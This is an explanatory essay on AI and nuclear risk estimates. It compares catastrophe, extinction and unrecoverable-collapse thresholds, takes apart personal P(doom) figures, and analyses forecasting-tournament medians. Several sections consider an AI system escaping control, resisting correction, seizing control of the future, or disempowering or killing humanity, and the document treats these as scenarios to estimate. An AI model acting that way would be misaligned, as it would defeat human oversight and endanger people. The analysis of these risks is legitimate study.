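# Catastrophe, extinction and recovery: why estimates of AI extinction can be low while estimates of nuclear catastrophe are high

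## What the numbers measure: catastrophe, extinction and permanent collapse

Scholars who study threats to humanity distinguish disasters that kill a very large number of people from disasters that nobody survives. The threats they discuss most include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). None of these has killed a large share of the world's population, so nobody can calculate the odds from a historical record, and the estimates are mostly judgments. The estimates also refer to different events. One may be for a war that kills ten million people and another for the death of everyone.

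Many people put the chance that AI ends the human species at 1 or 2 percent, or lower, and also think a nuclear catastrophe quite likely. These views are consistent because a nuclear war can kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave billions alive, so the likelier disaster need not be the likelier cause of extinction. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 76 participants gave a combined forecast of 2 percent on the question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, posted by the user lbiii (2024). *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys in which the share of US adults who thought a nuclear war within ten years very or fairly likely rose from 34 percent in February 2022 to 67 percent in February 2024.

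### How many deaths make a catastrophe

The lowest threshold in common use is 10 million deaths. Williams and colleagues, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, asked 110 nuclear experts for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least that many people before 2045. The experts' median answer was 5 percent, and the median among 41 superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions, was 1 percent. Williams and colleagues call such an event a "nuclear catastrophe". *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), a talk announcement from Harvard's Managing the Atom Project, describes a survey with the same design and medians but calls the event "large-scale nuclear war". The Harvard name is less likely to mislead, because 10 million people are only about one in 800 of those now alive.

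The usual threshold for a global catastrophe comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose results Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* defines such a catastrophe as an event that, within a five-year period, causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the humans alive when the period began. Today that means about 800 million people, eighty times the threshold for a large-scale nuclear war. Deaths from the cold and hunger of a nuclear winter count along with deaths from blast and fire.

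History may contain no event of this size. The Second World War killed about 80 million people, or about 3 to 4 percent of the world's population at the time. The blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, says the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20 percent of humanity, but over decades, so it is unclear whether either would qualify.

Earlier surveys used other thresholds, and their estimates varied with them. In 1997, eleven nuclear experts gave a median probability of 29 percent that nuclear weapons would be used in combat by 2047, which Williams and colleagues convert to 0.68 percent a year. In the 2022 tournament, about a dozen nuclear experts estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity. Their estimate works out at 0.11 percent a year, roughly a sixth as much. The panels were tiny and a quarter of a century apart,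 and the difference in thresholds cannot explain the whole gap. Quoting both figures as "the risk of nuclear war" would still be misleading, because a single battlefield strike would meet the first threshold, while the second requires hundreds of millions of deaths.

Extinction means that the last human dies. The tournament used a slightly looser test, a world population below 5,000, but even that is a strict one. According to a Scientific American article on whether AI could kill everyone, a pathogen that infected the whole world and killed 99.99 percent of its victims would leave more than 800,000 people alive, or 160 times the tournament's threshold. A few thousand people could eventually revive the species, according to the same article, so 5,000 is close to the minimum population for recovery.

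### Permanent losses that leave survivors

Some disasters would permanently ruin humanity's future even though many people survived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included such disasters in his definition of existential risk, which the review *Extinction of the human species* restates. Under this definition, an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

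In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why existential catastrophe should not be defined as extinction alone. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the harm must lie in dying out early. The definition would also exclude outcomes that alarm analysts just as much, such as a nuclear war or pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, a totalitarian regime that takes lasting control of the whole world, or climate change so extreme that the planet can never again feed as many people. She suggests counting as existential any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse.

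A definition like that is hard to use in a forecasting question because, as Greaves points out, an observer just after a global takeover could not be certain that it was permanent. The Forecasting Research Institute used numerical thresholds instead in a later study, in which people who disagreed about AI risk debated each other for eight weeks. It defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that world output stays below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or the population stays below 1 million, continuously for at least a million years, starting before 2100. The output threshold is about a hundredth of world output in 2022. Nobody will be able to check a forecast that runs for a million years, but participants can at least know what they are estimating.

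| Event | Threshold | Time condition | Scale against today's population or output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale nuclear war | At least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons | Before the forecast date | About 1 person in 800 dies |
| Global catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dies | Within five years | About 800 million people die |
| Extinction (tournament test) | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Before the forecast date | About 1 person in 1.6 million survives |
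| Unrecoverable collapse | Output under $1 trillion a year, or population under 1 million | For a million years, starting before 2100 | About 1% of output, or 1 person in 8,000, remains |

The thresholds differ in more than the number of deaths. The 800,000 survivors of the imagined pathogen would be far from extinct, but the outcome would count as a collapse if their descendants stayed below a million for long enough. A collapse of output does not require any particular number of deaths.

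Disempowerment is even harder to place in such a table. It means that humans survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them, for instance to a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. It need not involve any deaths. According to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on a forum about using evidence to do good, many longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future) would call it an existential catastrophe even if human welfare rose rapidly under AI rule, because humanity would have lost most of its potential. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its debaters to estimate when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, it noted that some of them might not consider this a bad outcome.

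### Two factors behind every extinction estimate

Take a cause, such as nuclear war, and write C for a global catastrophe from that cause and E for extinction from it. The definition of conditional probability gives:

P(E and C) = P(C) × P(E given C)

If every extinction is also a catastrophe, then "E and C" is the same event as E, and the formula becomes:

**P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe)**

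The last term is the conditional extinction probability, the chance that everyone dies once a global catastrophe of the stated kind has happened.

An event that kills everyone also kills a tenth of everyone, but the tournament's wording allows an exception. Its catastrophe question had a five-year window and its extinction question had none, so a decline over many centuries could end in extinction without ever counting as a catastrophe. This hardly matters for forecasts that stop at 2100. If no five-year period took more than 10 percent of the people alive at its start, fifteen such periods would leave at least 0.9 to the power of 15, or about 21 percent, of today's population, which is some 1.7 billion people. Falling from 8 billion to 5,000 by the end of the century would therefore require at least one five-year period that meets the catastrophe threshold, and the formula holds as long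 as the same cause is behind those deaths.

Both factors must refer to the same catastrophe, with the same death threshold and end date. A forecaster who multiplied the probability of a war with 10 million deaths by a conditional probability meant for the death of a tenth of humanity would get too high an answer, because the lower threshold includes much smaller wars. A nuclear war that an AI system started would count as both a nuclear and an AI catastrophe, so the extinction figures for separate causes cannot simply be added together.

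An invented forecaster shows how the puzzle dissolves. She gives a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a chance of 8 percent and an AI catastrophe 4 percent. She thinks that 1 in 100 nuclear catastrophes would kill everyone, against 30 in 100 for AI. Her extinction figures are then:

- Nuclear war: 8% × 1% = 0.08%
- AI: 4% × 30% = 1.2%

By her estimates, a nuclear catastrophe is twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but AI is fifteen times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. She can consistently say that AI will very probably not wipe out humanity, that a nuclear catastrophe is more likely than an AI one, and that AI is the greater threat to human survival.

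Her ranking of the extinction risks depends on the gap between 1 percent and 30 percent. If she lowered the conditional probability for AI to 2 percent, both extinction risks would be 0.08 percent. So the conditional figures need at least as much support as the headline figures. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters in the tournament gave geographical reasons for the low nuclear figure. They said a war between great powers would probably strike the Northern Hemisphere harder than the Southern, and that some people live on Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands that nobody would bother to target. They disagreed about how bad a nuclear winter would be. There is no comparable agreement about AI, even in outline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's debate study, one of the main points that divided the two sides was whether killing every living human would still be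 difficult for an advanced AI.

The same forecaster would have trouble stating her P(doom), the probability she gives to AI ending in disaster, though AI researchers are now often asked for theirs. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes it as an expert's best guess at the chance of an AI-induced "catastrophe or apocalypse", two nouns that cover different events. She could truthfully reply 1.2 percent or 4 percent, depending on what she counted as doom, and she might give a higher number than either if she included disempowerment. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) argues that the term is too ambiguous to be useful. Speakers often don't specify what they mean by "doom", what time span they have in mind, or whether they are assuming that somebody builds human-level AI.

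### Why analysts separate 99 percent from 100 percent

It may seem cold to insist on the difference between a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. The classic argument for doing so comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the closing pages of a long book on ethics and personal identity, Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population.
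3. A nuclear war that kills 100 percent.

Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He considers each worse than the one before and asks which of the two differences is larger. He thinks most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, but he believes the difference between 99 percent and 100 percent is "very much greater". The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If humanity survives, those few thousand years may be a tiny fraction of civilised history, and a war that kills the last 1 percent would prevent the rest. Parfit compares this whole possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed.

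Parfit expected two groups with little else in common to agree. Classical utilitarians, who measure outcomes by the sum of happiness, would count the lost happiness of all the people who never lived. Others, who care little for that sum and value science, art and progress towards a just world, would point out that the highest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead. Rendall, in a paper on the badness of extinction, quotes an estimate that the total war would be "something like a million times worse".

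Parfit's second war would leave 1 percent of the population alive, which today is about 80 million people. In the table's terms, the war is a global catastrophe but far from the threshold for extinction. The difference between his second and third outcomes equals "the rest of history" only if the survivors rebuild. If they and their descendants stayed at subsistence level until the Earth became uninhabitable, most of what Parfit valued would be lost in the second outcome too, and the difference would be smaller. He assumes recovery in this passage without defending it. Whether survivors would recover is a factual question about harvests, knowledge and institutions after a collapse, which no ethical theory can settle.

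The assumption also affects the arithmetic. Suppose that, in the invented example, a further 5 percent of nuclear catastrophes left survivors who never rebuilt. The probability of a nuclear existential catastrophe would then be 8% × (1% + 5%), or 0.48 percent, six times the figure for extinction alone. A low estimate of nuclear extinction is therefore reassuring only if survivors would be likely to rebuild.

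For this reason some analysts think that extinction is the wrong threshold. Greaves agrees, although she still considers extinction a useful concept. She adds that it is controversial whether early extinction would be enormously bad, or even bad at all. The answer is less clear on theories that judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, since on some versions people who are never born lose nothing. Theories that give far more weight to preventing suffering than to adding happiness may also give a different verdict, and some writers think that other animals would be better off without humans. She expects that even people who hold these views would want a word for catastrophes such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

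The practical objection to focusing on extinction is that readers can underestimate how worried a forecaster is. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the debate study thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and called the focus on extinction "confusing and possibly misleading". Someone with those views who reported a 2 percent chance of extinction would put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at about 10 percent.

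## Personal estimates taken apart

The best-known estimates of the danger from AI come from individuals, who usually give one percentage in an interview or a post. Many of these forecasts have no deadline, so nobody can score them. They are still useful as evidence of which disaster a person has in mind, what they think must go wrong first, and whether they expect anyone to survive.

### The figures in circulation

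At the low end, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) quotes a figure below 0.01 percent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, taken from a list on the website PauseAI. At the high end, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 99.99 percent for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist. Neither figure comes with a definition of doom. The second-hand figures for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton also differ, with about 50 percent in Growiec and Prettner and 10 to 20 percent in Axios. According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

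The time span of an estimate can also change when others repeat it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post. A week later *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted it correctly but then restated it as a chance of more than 10 percent by 2030. If the risk is the same every year, 10 percent over a decade is about 4 percent by the end of 2030, so the restatement more than doubles his estimate for that period.

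Other estimates are for events that might not kill everyone, or even anyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That phrase could cover many outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls an AI risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and its examples include mass unemployment. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of an irreversible loss of control in which "most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

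In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he considers "literally everyone on the planet dying" the most likely outcome. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports his estimate as above 50 percent within a decade.

| Person | Estimate | Date | Event and time span | Basis |
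|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | Reported 2026 | "Doom", undefined | Axios |
| Nate Soares | Above 50% | Reported 2026 | Extinction within a decade | IBTimes UK |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly"; no date | Remark to Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Reported 2026 | Extinction over a few decades | IBTimes UK |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | His own post |
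| Toby Ord | About 10% | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 | His own book |
| Gary Marcus | "Maybe 3%" | July 2025 | Literal extinction; no date | His own essay |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | Reported 2026 | "Doom", undefined | Growiec and Prettner |

In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", and that we can therefore learn little about the world from them. Some of the spread arises because the estimates in the table cover different events and dates. But Soares, Hubinger and Marcus are all estimating the chance that everyone dies, and they still disagree, with figures from about 3 percent to more than 50 percent.

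Several figures cluster around 10 percent, but that isn't very reassuring either. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of existential risk estimates, warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers. The database includes a 2019 estimate from Christiano that the risk of failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10 percent. Christiano said he had made the number up and would give different ones if asked again.

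### Marcus on survivors

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, has written more than most about who would survive an AI catastrophe. His 2023 essay *p(doom)* defines doom as extinction fairly soon, say within a hundred years, and a catastrophe as an incident that kills 1 percent or more of the population. That is about 80 million people today, a tenth of the threshold for a global catastrophe. He thinks such an incident is much more likely than extinction but doesn't give a probability for it.

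His reason is that extinction requires killing people in "every nook and cranny on earth", which would be hard even for someone trying to do it. Covid killed about 1 person in 1,000. A nuclear war would kill a very large number of people and set civilisation back immensely, but he doubts that it would kill everyone. In one of his scenarios for an AI catastrophe, criminals who have bet against the stock market use AI to shut down the American power grid and internet, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict escalates into war. AI starts this disaster, but conventional or nuclear weapons cause the deaths, so the chance that anyone survives is the same as in a war that started some other way.

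In May 2025 Marcus still thought extinction by AI was vanishingly unlikely. Two months later, *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* put his estimate at "maybe 3%". The launch of Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had alarmed him. The company could not stop the chatbot from producing antisemitic and violent text, and Musk said that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Marcus now feared that a very powerful and reckless person might spread an AI they could not control.

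Most of this concerns whether a catastrophe happens. Musk's plan to build tens of billions of robots also affects whether people would survive one, because robots all over the world could reach people a war would miss. But Marcus thought the chance of even a billion robots within the decade was near zero, and he repeated that humans are resourceful and genetically and geographically diverse. So he had mainly revised the probability of catastrophe.

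By September 2026 he was arguing the point about survivors against Hubinger and others. He wrote that even if machines were superintelligent and trying to take over, and nobody could unplug them, a forecaster would still have to explain how they would kill every human. He said he had never seen anyone do so with any sophistication.

The strength of this argument depends on the kind of catastrophe. Pandemics and wars leave survivors partly because nothing keeps searching for the people who escape. A hostile AI might keep searching, or it might make the planet uninhabitable by remaking it for its own purposes, which is one of Soares's fears. Marcus concedes in the 2023 essay that being unable to imagine a route to extinction is poor evidence that none exists. His case is strong for an AI-triggered war and weaker for a superintelligence that has already defeated every government, so a forecaster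 who adopts it has to estimate how likely each is.

### Ord's comparison of AI and nuclear war

The philosopher Toby Ord compared the two dangers directly in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Aird's database lists his estimates for the hundred years to 2120:

- Unaligned AI: about 1 in 10
- Engineered pandemics: about 1 in 30
- Nuclear war: about 1 in 1,000
- All causes together: about 1 in 6

These are probabilities of existential catastrophe, and Ord asked readers to take from them only the right order of magnitude. In *The Precipice*, he started his AI estimate from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that there was about an even chance of AI agents that outperform humans at almost every task within the century. Assuming that only such agents could cause the catastrophe, his 1 in 10 implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe once they exist. In the scenario he found most plausible,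 an AI system seizes control of the future. That could happen with billions of people still alive, so his 1 in 10 is not an estimate of extinction.

Ord's nuclear estimate of 1 in 1,000 is consistent with a substantial chance of nuclear war. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within the century were 10 percent, his estimate would mean that 1 such war in 100 leads to extinction or permanent collapse. If the chance of war were 30 percent, it would be 1 in 300. In both cases, nearly every war would leave survivors whose descendants rebuild, as Parfit assumed.

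Others have been far less confident. In 2018 Dave Denkenberger, who works on ways to feed people after a global disaster, combined a yearly probability of full-scale nuclear war with an estimate of how much of humanity's long-term potential the war would destroy. According to Aird, this gave an expected loss of 0.29 percent a year. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051 percent. If those rates held for a century, the losses would be about 25 percent and 5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for Ord. Denkenberger's figure should be higher because it also counts partial damage, and he may have thought war more likely. Neither seems enough to explain a gap of 50 to 250 times, so he was probably also more pessimistic about recovery. He based his damage estimate on a survey of seven people, including himself.

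In his lecture *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) said that climate risk was falling, but that a new arms race was possible and the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Such a rise would hardly affect his ranking. If the chance of nuclear war doubled and his view of recovery stayed the same, his nuclear figure would rise to 0.2 percent, a fiftieth of his figure for AI.

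A lower estimate for AI could reverse the ranking, however. In a 2020 reply to Ord, James Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at 0.05 percent, half of Ord's figure for nuclear war. Fodor considered only one pathway and said his estimates "should not be taken very seriously". He offered them to show how far he disagreed with Ord.

LeCun also appears to contradict Ord, but their rankings are compatible because they compare different outcomes. Axios quotes LeCun as saying that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He is comparing AI doom with a nuclear war, whether or not the war leaves survivors, while Ord compares permanent ruin from AI with permanent ruin from war.

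### Four factors behind one number

Ord explained only part of how he reached his figure, and most people in the table explain even less. Growiec and Prettner show how many different sets of beliefs could produce the same number. They split the probability of doom into four factors, each of which assumes that the relevant earlier steps have happened:

- p₁: within the chosen period, somebody builds transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans.
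- p₂: the AI takes over the most important decisions, and humans can no longer interfere.
- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but it is not corrigible, meaning that it does not correct them when new facts or side effects make them harmful.

Doom can come from an AI that is misaligned when it takes over or from one that goes wrong later, so the formula adds the two:

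**p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄**

With every factor at one half, early misalignment contributes 12.5 percent and later failure 6.25 percent, which makes 18.75 percent in all.

Growiec and Prettner then chose factor values that roughly reproduce the public estimates of well-known people. The values are their own illustrations, and they say readers should not attribute them to the people named. To their knowledge, nobody had asked experts to estimate the four factors. Six of their nine rows are enough to show the pattern.

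| Whose public figure the row imitates | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% |
| Dario Amodei | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% |
| "Superforecasters" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% |
| Yann LeCun | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% |

The Amodei and Musk rows have similar final figures for very different reasons. In the Amodei row, AI probably never takes over, but a takeover would usually end badly, whereas in the Musk row AI probably does take over and the result is usually good. If a takeover were certain (p₂ = 1), the Amodei figure would rise from 20 percent to 65 percent, and the Musk figure only from 15 percent to 19 percent.

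The formula does not include the chance that people survive a takeover. Growiec and Prettner define doom as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and any takeover by a misaligned AI counts as one or the other. One row reproduces the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, but that figure is an estimate of extinction alone. Converting the other rows to extinction estimates would require multiplying each by the chance that a takeover kills everyone. If that chance were 10 percent, the Amodei row would fall from 20 percent to about 2 percent, which many people consider low.

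### Three routes to 1.5 percent

Low estimates can conceal just as much disagreement. Three invented forecasters, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.5 percent:

- Ana: 10% chance of an AI takeover × 15% chance that everyone then dies
- Ben: 50% chance of powerful AI × 6% chance that it escapes control × 50% chance that everyone then dies
- Chloe: 5% chance of a global catastrophe from AI × 30% chance that everyone then dies

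Their figures for a disaster that leaves survivors are quite different, and so are their responses to a change in one factor.

| Forecaster | Chance of the disaster with survivors | One factor changes | New extinction estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8.5% | Everyone dies: 15% to 60% | 6% |
| Ben | 1.5% | AI escapes control: 6% to 30% | 7.5% |
| Chloe | 3.5% | Everyone dies: 30% to 3% | 0.15% |

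Ana's estimate for a takeover with survivors is nearly six times Ben's estimate for a loss of control with survivors. She might well be the most worried of the three, but a survey that asked only about extinction would record identical answers.

The larger a factor already is, the less it can raise the result. If Ben became certain that somebody would build powerful AI, his estimate would only double, to 3 percent, because he already gave that step a 50 percent chance. If he became certain that powerful AI would escape control, his estimate would rise to 25 percent. Evidence about control therefore matters much more to him than evidence about the pace of progress. Chloe's estimate depends heavily on survival. If she decided that AI catastrophes are about as survivable as Marcus thinks nuclear wars are, she might cut her 30 percent to 3 percent or less. Her estimate would then fall at least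 tenfold, even if she still thought a catastrophe was just as likely.

### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

Some analysts use more steps. In a report on existential risk from power-seeking AI, Joe Carlsmith divided the problem into six sub-questions and estimated each one. In a comment under Marcus's 2023 essay, Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student working on such calculations, says he sees the appeal of this approach. But he warns that it is hard to choose the right factors, combine them properly and be sure that nothing important is missing.

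A common objection to multiplying a long chain of probabilities is that it makes the final estimate too low, partly because forecasters are cautious about each step. If eleven steps were each 99 percent likely, the chance of all eleven would be about 90 percent. A forecaster who put each step at 90 percent, because near-certainty felt rash, would get 31 percent.

Treating the steps as independent can cause a larger error. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. Each of six steps towards disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening in the easy case and a 90 percent chance in the hard case. A forecaster who considers each step separately will give it a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the six estimates gives 1.6 percent. The correct answer is about 27 percent, because in the hard case all six steps are likely to happen together.

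Defenders of the method can reply that the multiplication is sound but the inputs are wrong. Each factor should be the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. If the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second factor should be 82 percent instead of 50. The third should be 89 percent, and later ones should approach 90. Multiplying these factors gives the right answer.

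The bias can also run the other way. A forecaster might list six things that must go right for humanity to stay safe and cautiously give each a 90 percent chance. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives a 47 percent chance of disaster. A forecaster who skips the steps may be swayed by a vivid story, since people often find a detailed scenario more convincing even though every added detail makes it less probable.

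One example suggests that an estimate built on a long chain of claims need not be small. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) revisits an estimate built on eleven claims, which had come to 3.38 percent a year earlier. Robins's own view of the claims now gives 42.22 percent, which would require an average of about 92 percent per claim if the probabilities were simply multiplied. He lowers this to 17.42 percent after other considerations. He had raised his probabilities for some claims, but he attributes most of the increase to dropping an adjustment that had cut the risk by more than a factor of ten. That adjustment had lowered his earlier figure more than the number of claims had.

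Leaving out a route to disaster biases the total downwards, and estimating the remaining factors carefully cannot correct this. In Growiec and Prettner's case where each factor is one-half, an analyst who left out the possibility that a well-behaved AI might go wrong later would underestimate the risk by a third.

The objection about independence applies especially to the step from takeover to extinction. A forecaster might multiply the chance of an AI takeover by the odds of survival from pandemics and nuclear wars. But an AI that had overcome every government's resistance would probably also be better than a virus at reaching remote islands. It might have no reason to kill the people there, which would make extinction less likely. The forecaster needs the chance that everyone dies given an AI capable of taking over, and past disasters provide little direct evidence about that.

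Englander thinks separate factors are useful partly because different specialists can answer different questions, though he had not seen this done much. Researchers at AI companies may be well placed to judge whether a system could escape control, but Marcus doubts that they know much about how wars work or how people survive them. A single P(doom) from such a researcher combines both judgments.

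## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Few people who publish a P(doom) also give a figure for disasters that leave survivors. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, had to estimate the chances of both global catastrophe and extinction, separately for nuclear weapons and for AI. They all used the same definitions and deadlines. Dividing the extinction estimate by the catastrophe estimate gives a rough idea of how survivable they thought each catastrophe would be.

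### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirteen of the experts specialised in nuclear weapons and about 30 in AI, while others worked on different dangers or on existential risk in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then joined separate online groups for superforecasters and experts. By the last of the four stages, participants had also seen the other group's forecasts and tried to persuade its members. Teams wrote up their arguments, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the work.

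Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction by 2100, because nobody would be left to collect the prize. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such questions comes slowly and that good short-range substitutes are hard to find. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and those who came closest scored highest. The organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations.

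Reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what others think. If everyone makes the same mistake, a participant who predicts the mistake will score well. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, cites some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores are also more accurate about the near future, but whether this holds for 2100 is unknown.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the full report's finding that about 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members worry about existential risk. Another commenter points out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared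 with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk, or unusually willing to believe that the risk is high.

Four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since a wrong forecast for 2100 would not embarrass them any time soon. Participants who commented on the announcement gave more practical reasons. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime, and another doubted that comment threads were adequate for the discussion.

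### Which catastrophes would leave survivors

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100 and the conditional extinction probabilities they imply.

| Cause | Group | Global catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | About 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Domain experts | 8% | 0.55% | About 7% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | About 18% |
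| AI | Domain experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

Like the invented forecaster in the first section, the superforecasters ranked the two dangers differently for catastrophe and for extinction. Their median probability for a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice that for an AI catastrophe, but their median for extinction from AI was about five times that for extinction from nuclear weapons. The order changed because they expected nearly every nuclear catastrophe to leave survivors and were much less sure that an AI catastrophe would. The experts' medians were higher for AI on both questions, but AI specialists gave the AI estimates and nuclear specialists gave the nuclear ones.

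The reversal also depends on the deadline. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause extinction by 2030, at 0.001 percent against 0.0001 percent. By 2050, they thought AI was the more likely cause of extinction, at 0.03 percent against 0.01 percent, although they still thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI one.

Their spending preferences followed a similar pattern. Hadshar reports that when superforecasters and experts allocated an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers to reducing existential risk, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. Participants also divided $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody yet spent anything on these risks. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the margin but deserved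 less money overall than nuclear risk.

The percentages in the last column are ratios of medians, which can differ from the median of the forecasters' own ratios. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 1, 4 and 10 percent, and the chance of extinction at 0.5, 0.04 and 0.1 percent. The medians are 4 percent and 0.1 percent, so their ratio is 2.5 percent. But the forecasters' own ratios are 50, 1 and 1 percent, so the median forecaster thinks 1 catastrophe in 100 would kill everyone. The error can be larger than in this example, and it can go in either direction.

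The medians for individual causes also don't add up to the median for total risk. The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters sum to about 0.47 percent, but their median estimate for all causes was 1 percent. Some of the difference may come from dangers that nobody listed, and some from forecasters' preference for round numbers.

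Even so, the gap between about 2 percent for nuclear weapons and 18 percent for AI is probably too large to result from the arithmetic alone. The gap also appears at every deadline, though all the implied probabilities rise with time.

| Extinction ÷ catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons, domain experts | 2% | 4% | 7% |
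| AI, superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI, domain experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |

One possible reason for the rise is that people expected later weapons and AI systems to be more dangerous. Another is that the last survivors of a catastrophe in 2029 might not die until after 2030. The earliest figures are also ratios of two very small numbers, so they could change a great deal if a forecaster typed 0.001 percent to mean "almost impossible".

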